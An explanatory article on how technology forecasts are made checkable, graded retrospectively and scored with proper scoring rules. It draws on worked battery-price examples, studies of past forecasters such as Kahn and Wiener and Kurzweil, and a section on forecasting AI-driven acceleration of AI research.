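# How Well Experts Forecast Technological Change, and How to Measure Forecaster Disagreement

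## What a technology forecast claims, and what makes it checkable

Technology forecasting means predicting what a machine, material or process will be able to do, when it will arrive and how fast it will spread. The modern discipline began with the military. In 1945 a committee under Theodore von Karman reviewed wartime technology for the US Army Air Forces and suggested what to research next. The RAND Corporation, which advised the Air Force, then developed the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and may revise their own. Private companies took up forecasting in the 1960s and 1970s, according to *Existing Technology Forecasting Methodologies*, a survey of the field by the US National Academies, a scientific advisory body.

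Gardner and Tetlock (2011), in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, complained that corporations and governments spend huge sums on forecasts and little or nothing on finding out how accurate they are. They recount that the economist Kenneth Arrow, as a young army statistician, found that the month-ahead weather forecasts were worthless and warned his superiors. He was told that the commanding general knew this but needed the forecasts for planning.

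### From a remark to a question

The forecast "electric-car batteries will soon be cheap" can't be checked because it doesn't define "soon" or "cheap". If prices stay high for three years, the forecaster can say that "soon" meant five. If prices halve, a critic can say that the batteries are still expensive. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes two standard defences of a forecaster whose prediction seems to have failed, that the event almost happened or that it will happen eventually. Hedging makes a forecast even harder to check, since "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 0.1 or as high as 0.9, depending on context.

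To make the remark checkable, we can replace "cheap" with the average price of a battery pack for a battery-electric car, in US dollars per kilowatt-hour of storage, and "soon" with the calendar year 2030. The question must specify the pack because the bare cells inside it cost less, and the dollars need a fixed year (say 2025) to remove the effect of inflation. The question also needs a data source, and the annual battery price survey by BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, is suitable. The answer is the figure for 2030 in the first edition of the survey that covers that year, even if later editions revise it. If BloombergNEF has dropped the survey, a named substitute replaces it, and if the substitute has also been discontinued, the question is void.

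Resolving the question means applying that rule to decide what happened, using a procedure fixed in advance. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines*, the rules of a large forecasting website, cover the same steps and add others. Question writers should define terms without worrying about pedantry, consider borderline cases, and plan for a data source that stops publishing. Only the site's administrators decide outcomes, so the person who wrote a question can't reinterpret it later. The administrators normally reject any question that would take them more than about 15 minutes to resolve.

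The battery question also has edge cases. Some carmakers build their own packs and pay no market price for them. Others may switch to sodium cells, and the question should state whether those count. Ambiguity in ordinary words causes as much trouble. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up*, a guide to posing questions to AI forecasting agents, gives the example "Will Waymo expand to London?" For Waymo, a driverless-taxi company, "expand" could mean issuing a press release, getting a testing permit or carrying a paying passenger, and those events come months apart.

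Metaculus also recommends the clairvoyance test, which it credits to the psychologist Philip Tetlock. A question passes if someone who could see the future could say definitively whether the event occurred. "Will the US decline as a world power?" fails. In its guidelines, Metaculus suggests breaking it into questions that pass, such as whether the US will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's GDP rankings before 2050, or whether the dollar will stop being the leading reserve currency.

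A checkable question is always a substitute for the thing people were arguing about, and it loses something of the original. A country could keep the top reserve currency and decline in most other ways, and a price war among battery makers could lower the surveyed price without anyone having built a better battery. How good a substitute the question is remains a matter of judgement that no resolution rule can settle.

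### Three ways to answer it

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the survey puts the price at $100 in 2026 and that the price has been falling by 10% a year. A point forecast gives a single value, such as $70 in 2030. A probability forecast gives the chance of one event, such as a 65% chance that the price will be below $80 in 2030. A distribution forecast spreads probability over every possible price. For example, it might give a 10% chance of a price below $50, a 50% chance of one below $70, and a 90% chance of one below $95.

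The distribution holds the most information, because anyone can read from it the chance that the price will fall below any level they care about. A point forecast leaves out how sure the forecaster was. Suppose two forecasters both give $70 as their point forecast, and the price turns out to be $95. The first, who gave the distribution above, put a one-in-ten chance on a price at least that high, so the result is unlucky but not damning. The second was nearly sure that the price would land between $65 and $75, and has failed badly. Their point forecasts alone would not show this difference.

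If the price comes in at $85, that doesn't refute the forecaster who gave a 65% chance to "below $80", because she left a 35% chance that it would be $80 or more. Only a run of such forecasts can show whether events she gives a 65% chance happen about 65% of the time. Scoring rules, the formulas that grade stated probabilities against outcomes, are also most useful over many questions.

The horizon is the time between making a forecast and the date it is about, here four years. A good record at one horizon is weak evidence of accuracy at a longer one. Gardner and Tetlock use weather forecasters as their model of good practice, but they put the useful limit of weather forecasts at about a week.

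A forecast should also be compared with a baseline, a simple rule that takes no insight. The battery question has two obvious baselines. Assuming no change gives $100, and assuming the trend continues gives 100 × 0.9⁴, or about $66. If the true figure turns out to be $68, the forecaster who gave $70 missed by $2, the no-change rule by $32, and the trend rule by a little over $2. Her forecast was much more accurate than the no-change rule but only slightly more accurate than the trend rule. In a field with a steady trend, the no-change rule is too easy to beat for beating it to show that a forecaster knows the field.

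The National Academies prefer to judge a forecast by whether the decisions people base on it turn out better than they would have without it, rather than by its accuracy. This standard is reasonable for someone who buys forecasts, but it requires knowing what would have happened without the forecast, which is harder to establish than a battery price.

### Working, getting cheaper, getting used

People who forecast a technology may be predicting different things. One is whether it will work, such as whether a solid-state battery, which has a solid in place of the usual liquid between its electrodes, will survive years of use in a car. Another is how cost or performance will change, as in the price question. A third is how widely people will use the product, such as what share of new cars in 2030 will run on batteries alone. The definition that the National Academies quote includes invention,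 timing, performance and rate of diffusion, but the methods they go on to describe differ in which of these they forecast.

Past figures for a technology's cost and performance are usually available, and a forecaster can extrapolate from them. The National Academies give the example of Moore's law, the steady historical improvement in computer processing. Adoption follows an S-curve, growing slowly at first, then quickly, then leveling off as the market fills up. Extending early sales in a straight line would eventually predict more sales than the market could absorb. Two standard techniques, Gompertz and Fisher-Pry analysis, fit S-curves to early data to estimate when a new product will displace an old one.

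Before a technology works, forecasters have no data series to extrapolate, so they rely on expert judgement or on analogy with earlier inventions. In one structured form of analogy, at least five experts list past cases and rate how similar each is to the present one. An administrator then applies a rule fixed beforehand, such as using the outcome of the most similar case as the forecast.

A good record in one kind of forecast is therefore little evidence of skill in another. Judging whether a battery cell will work takes knowledge of materials, predicting the price of the pack takes knowledge of factories and production volumes, and predicting electric car sales takes knowledge of buyers, charging points, subsidies and petrol cars. A price forecast can also be somewhat off and still be useful, while a yes-or-no forecast about an invention is either right or wrong, and a forecaster may face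 only a handful of them in a career. Even within cost forecasting, a past record can become a poor guide to future accuracy because, as the National Academies caution, extrapolation gets harder once the forces behind a trend change.

### Who makes the forecasts

The label "domain expert" covers people with a wide range of backgrounds. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot survey about the pace of AI progress. The survey's expert group had eight members, who qualified through experience in either technical AI research or AI forecasting. One had a doctorate in computer science, one had a master's degree in a relevant area, and three more had done machine-learning research. METR says the group does not represent AI experts in general. A headline reading "experts expect" could rest on a panel like this one, so it helps to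 check who was on it.

Superforecasters are generalists with unusually accurate records. The term comes from a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran from 2011 to 2015. Each year the winning team, the Good Judgment Project led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, grouped the top 2% of its forecasters into teams. Tetlock and colleagues report that these forecasters' accuracy did not fall back towards the average, although some experts the project consulted had expected it to, as it would if they had just been lucky. METR's pilot used a slightly wider definition that also includes people with high accuracy on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting platform.

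That record is real, but it covers a particular kind of question. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the tournament mostly asked about geopolitical events between a month and a year away, and the organisers chose questions to which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%. Forecasts of battery prices four years out, or of an event with a one-in-a-thousand chance, are well outside what the tournament tested. Superforecasters may still do better than the alternatives on such questions, but the tournament can't show that they do.

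Institutions also make forecasts. Energy agencies project the same measures of supply and demand in each edition, so outsiders can compare old projections with what happened. In economics, the Survey of Professional Forecasters has collected expectations of inflation, growth and unemployment since the 1960s. Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute, interviewed in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), wants to track beliefs about catastrophic risks over time in a similar way.

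Statistical models range from simple rules, such as assuming that last year's change will repeat, to elaborate fitted equations. They can serve as forecasters or as a baseline for judging other forecasters. In the best-known study of expert prediction, they did well enough to embarrass the experts.

### What Tetlock found

Tetlock published that study in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. He collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 specialists over almost two decades. Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, explains that participants divided ten points among three possible outcomes for each political or economic event, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. According to Gardner and Tetlock's summary, the average expert was only slightly more accurate than random guessing and slightly less accurate than simple rules that predicted more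 of the same. Formal statistical models were more accurate than all the participants.

How experts thought mattered more than their credentials or access to secret information. "Foxes", who drew on many sources and doubted themselves, beat random guessing and sometimes beat simple forecasting rules. "Hedgehogs", who explained events through one big idea and often called things certain or impossible, did worse than random guessing.

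Non-experts did worse than experts, as Collins points out in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, so the popular summary of the result as "experts know nothing" is too strong. Expertise helped up to about the level of an attentive reader of a good newspaper, but more expertise beyond that brought no further gains.

The 2005 study did not test the kind of technology forecast discussed here. The volunteers were economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists, and they sorted political and economic events into three categories. Nobody asked chip engineers about chips, or asked anyone to forecast the price of a component ten years ahead, so the results don't carry over directly to an engineer's cost forecast. Tetlock and colleagues also later conceded that the study was not designed to draw out optimal performance. Participants worked alone and anonymously, with no public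 winners or losers. In the IARPA tournament, with training, teamwork and better ways of combining answers, the Good Judgment Project's best methods outperformed the simple average of untrained people working alone by 60%.

### A live case: AI that improves AI

The methods matter most where people disagree and the answer isn't yet known, as in the dispute over whether AI systems that do AI research would speed up AI progress several-fold. The argument that they would, which is often both the optimistic and the alarming case, is that better AI does more of the research, which produces better AI sooner, until years of progress fit into months. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes the end point as a system that autonomously designs and develops its own successor, and adds that this has not happened and is not inevitable. Naam (2026) is sceptical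 in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* lists his grounds, including that each gain in AI capability should buy a smaller speed-up and that further acceleration would take exponentially more computing power and money. Evidence from inside a laboratory now exists, but it is hard to use. METR examined Anthropic for 11 weeks in 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, though Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the figure runs from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. METR also discloses, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's evaluators found most informative.

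Forecasts in this dispute are often more specific than a casual remark but less precise than a well-defined forecasting question. In *Import AI 455*, Clark (2026) gives a chance of at least 60% that AI research with no human involvement will happen by the end of 2028. This forecast includes a date and a minimum probability, but the event is the existence of a system that "could plausibly" build its own successor, and a clairvoyant would have to ask what counts as plausible.

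METR's 2025 pilot asked for the probability that, before 2029, some two-year period would see as large a relative increase in effective compute as the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power, and its algorithms need only half as much to reach the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. Fitting six years of growth into two means cubing the annual growth factor, which is a higher bar than "three times faster" may suggest. For example, if effective compute had grown tenfold a year, it would have grown a millionfold in six years, and matching that in two years would require growth of a thousandfold a year.

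The question has a quantity and a deadline. Its weak point is the data source, because nobody publishes effective compute the way BloombergNEF publishes battery prices, and no single benchmark can compare models of very different ability. METR therefore proposed a theoretical panel of experts who would judge the relative economic value of the models. In the pilot, the experts gave a median chance of 20% and the superforecasters 8%. Participants' written reasons suggest that some of them understood the terms differently despite the careful definitions, so part of that gap may come from different interpretations of the question.

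## Grading old predictions that carried no probabilities

Most past forecasts of technology state only that something will exist by a certain year. The forecasters gave no probabilities and wrote no resolution rules, so anyone grading the forecasts has to write the rules decades later, already knowing what happened. In two studies of technology forecasts looking more than ten years ahead, the reported success rates range from 14% to 89%, and a good part of that gap comes from how the forecasts were graded.

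### From a list to a score

*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018), a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gives the fullest account of the procedure. It covers 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, mostly by governments and international bodies. The analysts took as many forecasts as they could from each document, which kept them from picking out the memorable ones. A statement qualified if it made a prediction at least ten years ahead, was old enough to check, came from an identifiable forecasting method and was worded specifically enough. The analysts found that 761 of the 769 statements met these criteria.

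The analysts split compound statements before grading them. Mullins gives the example of a prediction that there will be more error messages and that they will be more helpful, which becomes two forecasts. Without splitting, a half-right statement would have to count as fully right or fully wrong. However, splitting gives the easy half (there will be more error messages) as much weight as the hard half.

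The analysts wrote a dictionary to give vague words fixed meanings. "Soon" means one to five years, "several" means four to ten, and "substantial" growth means more than 30%. Statements with "will", "likely" or "probably" all count as firm predictions, while those with "may" or "perhaps" are excluded. These definitions are arbitrary, but they keep a grader from reading "soon" generously for one forecaster and strictly for another. Because "will" and "probably" count the same, the grades don't distinguish a forecaster who was certain from one who thought the odds were two in three.

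Graders also need a rule for what counts as "on time." Mullins allows an error of 30% of the horizon in either direction, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeds only if the event happens between 1997 and 2003. For a 30-year forecast, the allowance is nine years either way.

The analysts then looked for at least two independent sources on whether and when each event happened. They could settle only 435 of the 761 forecasts, and about 41% of those needed at least moderate interpretation. One forecast from 1964 said that by 1984 the military would use a "lightweight, rocket-type personnel armament". That describes the bazooka, which dates from 1942, so the analysts suspected they were misreading it. Of the 435 forecasts, 152 (35%) succeeded.

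Ideally, several people grade each statement without seeing one another's marks, and the study reports how often they agree. Raw agreement can be misleading because graders sometimes agree by chance. Suppose two graders each mark 80 of 100 statements as true. If they picked those 80 at random, they would both say "true" about 64 times and "false" about 4 times, for 68% agreement. If they actually agree on 80%, they have covered only 12 of the 32 points between chance and perfect agreement. Cohen's kappa, the usual statistic for this, is 12 divided by 32, or an unimpressive 0.38. In Mullins's study, a senior analyst reviewed each verdict. That catches mistakes but doesn't measure disagreement, because the reviewer has already seen the first grader's verdict.

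### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

The best-known list of predictions comes from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. It names 100 technical innovations "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century". *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reports that a panel graded all 100 and judged fewer than half good and timely. Albright also sorted the predictions into nine fields. About 80% of those in computers and communication had come true, while no other field reached much more than 50%. He attributes the success in that field to rising capability and falling cost, trends already visible in computing in 1967.

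In *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, Muehlhauser (2016) reports that a panel of eight experts independently rated each forecast on a five-point scale: "Bingo" (1), "Okay" (2), "Not Yet" (3), "Oops" (4) and "What?" (5), as in "What were they thinking?" Forecasts with an average rating of 2 or lower counted as accurate, and about 45% met that standard. The top-rated forecasts included pervasive business use of computers and direct satellite broadcasts to homes. Human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining were rated near the bottom.

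Under this cut-off, one expert's "Not Yet" is enough to fail a forecast that all the others think came true, unless at least one of them rates it "Bingo". If seven experts rate a forecast "Okay" and the eighth says "Not Yet", for example, the average is 2.125 and the forecast fails. A majority vote might well have given Kahn and Wiener a higher score.

The panellists differed greatly in how many forecasts they thought had come true. They agreed most on plainly worded items such as the satellite broadcasts, and least on vague ones such as "New techniques for keeping physically fit and/or acquiring physical skills", which could describe almost any fitness product or class.

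Muehlhauser also tries to work out how confident Kahn and Wiener were. They wrote that for each innovation one could find a responsible opinion that success had "a great likelihood", and that they would probably agree in 90–95% of cases. This could mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the 100 innovations to happen, or, more mildly, that they gave 90 to 95 of them a good chance each, perhaps 65% to 90%.

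He prefers the first reading because the book also lists 25 "less likely" possibilities. Kahn and Wiener called these even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five", which means odds between 1:5 and 5:1, or chances between 17% and 83%. If everything on the main list was more likely than that, they gave each item a chance above 83%, and a success rate of 45% shows extreme overconfidence. The argument assumes that every item on the main list was more likely than every item on the second, but the second list may have been less likely only on average. Even so, the lowest chance on the milder reading, 65% for each item, implies about 60 successes. Kahn and Wiener were probably overconfident, though the strict cut-off makes it hard to say by how much.

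Mullins scored the same book at 12 out of 32, or 37.5%. Mullins's sample, unlike Albright's, included forecasts about population and the labour force as well as inventions, and Mullins also applied the 30% window. The two results are close, but they don't confirm each other, because they come from grading different statements by different rules.

### Three-quarters right, or one in seven

Kott and Perconti (2018), both of the US Army Research Laboratory, got a much better result in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They took 81 statements about the military technology of 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a novel. Ten senior Army scientists graded the statements in their own fields, making 637 assessments, with at least four graders per statement. They counted a technology as having arrived if a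 finished system had passed its tests, was on sale or was in use, even experimentally, in any developed country. Graders could also award part marks, and the average score was 0.76.

The paper offers two other measures. The first counts every statement with at least half marks as a success, which gives a rate of 81%. The same data give 73% if a success needs more than half marks. The second measure only requires a statement to point to a research area that has advanced and is still active, which gives 89%. It is the weakest evidence of foresight, because a field can attract money and make progress for decades without producing the predicted machine.

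Several features of the list also helped the score. Kott and Perconti left out statements that were too vague to assess. One remaining item says that computers will be widely used on the battlefield, which was a safe prediction in the late 1990s. Another says that electromagnetic guns will not be available on ground or air platforms, while the novel puts one on an aerial gunship, so one of the two predictions was almost certain to be correct. Other choices could have lowered the score. Kott and Perconti changed "possible, if research succeeds" to "will be available", and they published the paper in 2018, when some technologies still had two years to arrive.

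The graders disagreed on some items. Of the eight who judged whether a tank, gun or mortar would operate unmanned, six gave full marks, one gave 0.7 and one gave zero. Where marks differed, Kott and Perconti took the prevailing view rather than averaging, and gave extra weight to the graders they thought most knowledgeable. They describe agreement between graders as high but give no figure for it. They also did not count technologies that arrived but that nobody on the list had predicted. They call this a far more profound limitation, and for an army it surely is, since an unexpected weapon can do more harm than a predicted one that never appears.

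In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) tested whether nine attributes of a forecast affected its accuracy. Only the forecasting method and the horizon had a statistically significant effect. Accuracy was higher for quantitative methods than for qualitative ones, and for short horizons than for long ones. According to Kott and Perconti's summary, about 38–39% of the forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14% of longer-range forecasts.

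Kott and Perconti remark that their 76% is far higher than this 14%, but the two figures measure different things. Fye and colleagues used the same 30% window as Mullins, who was a co-author. Under that rule, a forecast made in 1996 for 2020 succeeds only if the technology arrives between about 2013 and 2027. A forecast of a drone that armies were already flying in 2005 would therefore count as a failure, whereas Kott and Perconti would count it as a success because they accept anything that exists by 2020.

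Mullins's 2018 study, which also covers economics, population and other subjects, complicates the finding about horizons. It found similar success rates for forecasts ten years ahead (34%), 11 to 20 years ahead (33%) and more than 20 years ahead (36%). But longer forecasts are easier to get right by chance, because the window in which an event counts as a success grows with the horizon. To estimate how often guesses would succeed, Mullins assumes that an event is equally likely to happen in any year of a 59-year span. A ten-year forecast has a seven-year window, so a guess succeeds 7 times in 59, or 12% of the time. A 30-year forecast has a 19-year window, so a guess succeeds 32% of the time. By this measure, the ten-year forecasts did nearly three times as well as guessing, and 30-year forecasts would need a success rate much higher than 36% to match them.

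The yardstick is questionable because it assumes that every predicted event happens at some point in those 59 years, and human hibernation did not. After receiving the results, Muehlhauser called the guessing models in both studies unconvincing in his Open Philanthropy review, *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*.

In the 2018 study, 48% of forecasts from quantitative trends succeeded, against 16% of those from expert opinion. But nearly all the expert forecasts came from one 1964 RAND report, so we can't tell whether the low rate was due to the method or to that report. The study also claims that every method beat guessing, although the experts' rate was below its 21% average for guesses. Its test had only failed to show that the experts did worse than guessing.

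Fye and colleagues found that expert methods produced the most forecasts whose events happened, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when events would happen. Grading that ignores dates will therefore favour expert methods over quantitative ones, and strict grading of dates will do the reverse.

### From 86% to 7%

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil has claimed that 86% of his predictions were accurate. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis repeated the figure, writing that of 147 predictions since the 1990s, 115 were correct and another 12 were "essentially correct", meaning off by a year or two. The programmer Dan Luu regraded the predictions in the Wikipedia list that Diamandis cited, using the version online when he cited it, and put their accuracy at 7%.

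Leniency about dates explains very little of this gap. Without the 12 near misses, the claimed rate falls from 86% to 78%. The other 71 points depend on which statements count as predictions and what it means for a prediction to come true.

Suppose someone predicted in 1995 that by 2010 people would dictate to their computers instead of typing. Dictation software was on sale well before 2010, so the prediction succeeds under a rule like Kott and Perconti's. If the grader asks whether many people used it, the answer is doubtful, and if the grader asks whether it had replaced typing, the prediction plainly failed. A grader who always asks the easiest question and one who always asks the hardest can therefore score the same list of predictions very differently, even if both get every fact right.

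One of Kurzweil's real predictions leaves graders less room for interpretation. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was growing by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would grow by more than a year every year. According to Luu, the actual rate when he wrote was about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Growth came nowhere near the predicted rate of more than a year every year, though a very lenient grader could give some credit because lifespans kept rising.

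Luu's 7% is much more plausible than the 86%, and readers can check the details of the grading. But Luu graded alone and has a strong view about why Kurzweil goes wrong, so a panel might have settled on a higher number. Luu's score for the physicist Michio Kaku shows how much such figures can depend on a single judgment. Kaku gets 3%, or 6% if one half-right prediction earns full credit, which implies that Luu graded about 17 predictions and gave credit only for that one.

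Like Kurzweil, Mark Anderson, who publishes a technology newsletter and makes yearly predictions, scored lower when someone else graded him. His advertised success rate was 94%, though it's unclear whether he made the claim himself. Van de Casteele (2016), in *2015 Technology Predictions*, found a rate of about 60% for one year and worse results in earlier years.

### Is the record bad or fine?

Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists to avoid picking favourites, and found that every one with predictions old enough to judge had a poor record. Patrick Dixon, a business author, did best on concrete predictions, with 10% correct. Luu blames the futurists' habit of applying one big idea, often exponential growth, to everything with only a superficial knowledge of each subject. In this they resemble Tetlock's hedgehogs. Luu also picked from memory some people with better records,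 including the software engineer Steve Yegge, who got 50% correct. They knew their subjects well and tended to learn from their mistakes.

Karnofsky (2022), in *The track record of futurists seems ... fine*, reaches a milder verdict. He looked at the non-fiction predictions of three science-fiction writers, most of them for 30 to 50 years ahead or more. He reports that Isaac Asimov got about half right, with predictions that were far from obvious. Arthur C. Clarke was right about as often, but his successes were less impressive, and Robert Heinlein got closer to 35% right. Karnofsky wanted to know whether such records discredit long-range AI forecasts, which he considers much more careful than the writers' predictions.

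The two verdicts conflict less than they seem to. Luu and Karnofsky both treat 50% as a good result, Luu for Yegge and Karnofsky for Asimov, but they disagree about whose record should represent futurism. Luu's evidence is a good reason to distrust professional futurists who apply one theory to every subject. Karnofsky's evidence shows that bold predictions made half a century ahead sometimes come true, but three famous writers are too small a sample to show how often.

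*Futurism's Track Record* takes a position between them, based on the author's impressions from reading many old predictions rather than on a count. It rates futurists as fairly accurate about what would become feasible but often too optimistic about when. Fye et al. and Mullins both found that events were as likely to come early as late. But a grader can calculate an error in years only for an event that has happened, and Mullins had event dates for only 236 of the 423 forecasts in the final sample. Many of the others predicted things that still hadn't arrived. Leaving them out hides much of the optimism, so the two studies don't refute the impression that futurists often expect things too soon.

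### Why the percentages don't compare

Kott and Perconti's sources scored 76%, Asimov 50%, Kahn and Wiener 45% and Kurzweil 7%, but these results can't be fairly ranked because different graders applied different rules to statements that were not equally hard. The textbook section *Learning from Past Forecasts and Assessments* reports that George Wise, who sorted old forecasts into 18 areas of technology in 1976, found success rates from 18% for housing to 78% for the best area. A mediocre forecaster who stuck to the easy areas could therefore score higher than a much better one who wrote about housing.

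Suppose that in 2026 two forecasters each make five predictions about battery cars in 2036, and that same year someone asks well-informed outsiders how likely each prediction is to come true.

| Forecaster | Statement about 2036 | Outsiders' chance | Came true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Some new cars will still burn petrol | 99% | Yes |
| Cautious | Battery packs will cost less than in 2026 | 95% | Yes |
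| Cautious | At least ten carmakers will sell battery cars | 99% | Yes |
| Cautious | Firms will still be researching better batteries | 99% | Yes |
| Cautious | Norwegians will buy more battery cars than petrol cars | 98% | Yes |
| Bold | Battery packs will cost under a quarter of the 2026 price | 10% | Yes |
| Bold | Most new battery cars will use solid-state cells | 10% | No |
| Bold | Half of new heavy lorries worldwide will run on batteries | 15% | Yes |
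| Bold | Sodium cells will outsell lithium cells in cars | 10% | No |
| Bold | Most public chargers will fill a car in five minutes | 15% | No |

The cautious forecaster scores 100% and the bold one 40%. The outsiders' chances add up to 4.9 expected successes on the cautious list and 0.6 on the bold one. So the cautious forecaster told people almost nothing they didn't already believe, while the bold one was right more than three times as often as they expected. The bold list would have been more useful to someone deciding whether to build a lorry factory. Still, five statements are too few to rule out luck. If the outcomes are independent, the outsiders' chances imply two or more successes on the bold list about one time in nine.

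Real forecasters also get high scores by making safe predictions. Luu gives the economist Bryan Caplan a score of 100%, and explains that Caplan mostly made very conservative predictions and took the opposite side of other people's bad bets.

Vague wording also distorts comparisons. Open Philanthropy quotes a 1964 forecast that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. It could have come true in different decades, depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people. Scores for such forecasts depend on how the grader interprets them, but leaving them out means the forecaster isn't penalized for being vague. John Naisbitt, the author of *Megatrends*, wrote so vaguely that Luu couldn't give him a percentage, whereas Kurzweil named dates and thresholds and got 7%.

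Survivorship can also bias the grades. People mostly grade the lists they still remember, and a forecaster whose predictions all failed unnoticed is less likely to be remembered. Something similar can happen within a list. Mullins's analysts left out more than 300 forecasts, partly because they couldn't find good enough evidence of what had happened. If failed technologies leave fewer records than successful ones, the remaining forecasts will look more accurate than the whole set.

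If the forecasters had given probabilities, a proper scoring rule could have rewarded justified confidence and penalised false certainty. But a forecaster with a good score may have picked easy questions, so it would still be useful to know what probabilities well-informed outsiders would have given at the time. Nobody polled such people in 1967 about Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations, and anyone estimating their answers now knows how the century ended.

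## Scoring forecasts given as probabilities

If Kahn and Wiener had given a probability for each of their hundred innovations, a grader could have scored the list with a formula. The choice of formula matters because some give forecasters a reason to state probabilities they don't believe. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Brier's 1950 paper on weather forecasting with the first attempt at a scoring rule that forecasters could not "play" by reporting dishonestly.

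### Making honesty pay

Most scoring rules assign a penalty, so lower scores are better. A rule is proper if no answer has a lower expected penalty than the probability the forecaster actually believes. It is strictly proper if every other answer has a higher expected penalty.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance is q but states p. Her penalty will be (1 − p)² with probability q and p² with probability 1 − q, so she expects

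q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Her answer p affects only the term (p − q)², which is zero if p = q and positive otherwise, so the Brier score is strictly proper.

Absolute error, the distance between the probability and the outcome, fails the test, though it looks just as reasonable. A forecaster who believes q and reports p expects a penalty of q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p, or q + p(1 − 2q). If q is below one half, this rises with p, so the best answer is zero. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, also shows this. A forecaster who believes 30% expects a penalty of 0.42 if she says 30% and only 0.30 if she says 0%. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* uses the example of rolling a six with a fair die, where a naive scoring rule gives a better average score for answering 5% than for answering 17%, the true chance.

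Rescaling a proper score can introduce the same flaw. Because squared probabilities are hard to interpret, Kučinskas and colleagues propose a Brier Index, which is one minus the square root of the average Brier score, written as a percentage. They claim that it is strictly proper because it ranks forecasters in the same order as the Brier score. A reader replied that for a single question the index is one minus the absolute error. The reader is right, because taking a square root preserves the order of existing scores but can change which answer has the best expected score. Over hundreds of questions the distortion is negligible, since one answer barely moves the average. The index is fine for reporting results, but it would be a bad way to pay someone for one forecast.

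### Events, dates, costs and percentiles

Four scores cover most technology questions. In the table, y is what actually happened.

| Score | What the forecaster states | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | The chance p of an event (y is 1 or 0) | (p − y)² |
| Log | The chance of each outcome, or a density over values | −ln(probability or density at y) |
| CRPS | A full distribution, where F(x) is the chance of a value up to x | ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx |
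| Quantile (pinball) | A value z for the percentile at level α | α(y − z) if y is above z, otherwise (1 − α)(z − y) |

The Brier and log scores suit yes-or-no events. For a date or a cost, the usual choice is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). To score a battery price forecast, an analyst calculates the Brier score for the forecaster's probability that the price will be at or below a given threshold, then integrates that score over all possible thresholds. The result is in dollars. For a date, the thresholds are points in time and the result is in years.

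If a forecaster gives a single value with no spread, the CRPS equals the absolute error, so a grader can compare point forecasts and distribution forecasts on one scale. Absolute error is harmless here because it rewards stating the median, which is a sensible best guess for a price. For a yes-or-no outcome, the median is 0 or 1 unless the chance is exactly even, so absolute error would reward forecasters for overstating their certainty.

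The log score also works for dates, but it ignores near misses. Suppose a technology arrives in 2034. One forecaster gave a 10% chance to 2034 and 90% to 2035, while another gave 10% to 2034 and 90% to 2060. Both get a log score of 2.3, because the score depends only on the probability given to the right year. The CRPS is 0.8 years for the first forecaster and 21 years for the second. Krüger, Lerch and colleagues (2019), in *Predictive Inference Based on Markov Chain Monte Carlo Output*, consider the choice between ignoring and rewarding near misses ultimately subjective. But a one-year miss on a technology's arrival rarely does as much harm as a 26-year miss, which favours the CRPS.

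A technology may also never arrive. The CRPS requires a distribution with a finite average, which a forecast with a 20% chance of "never" doesn't have. The question writer can solve this by naming a final year, such as 2060, and adding up the Brier scores only up to that year. Forecasts of a cost that might fall tenfold need a different adjustment, because an error of $10 matters much more at $20 than at $200. Scoring the logarithm of the cost gives equal percentage errors the same weight.

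Expert surveys often ask for a few percentiles instead of a full distribution, and the quantile score, which adds up a penalty for each percentile, suits those answers. The two battery forecasters described earlier both gave $70 as their point forecast before the price came in at $95. The cautious one put the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles at $50, $70 and $95, for penalties of 4.5, 12.5 and 0, a total of 17. If the overconfident one put them at $67, $70 and $73, the penalties are 2.8, 12.5 and 19.8, a total of about 35. The difference comes mostly from the 90th percentile, because the price was $22 above the overconfident forecaster's. If the price had come in at $70, the overconfident forecaster would have done better, with a total penalty of 0.6 compared with 4.5.

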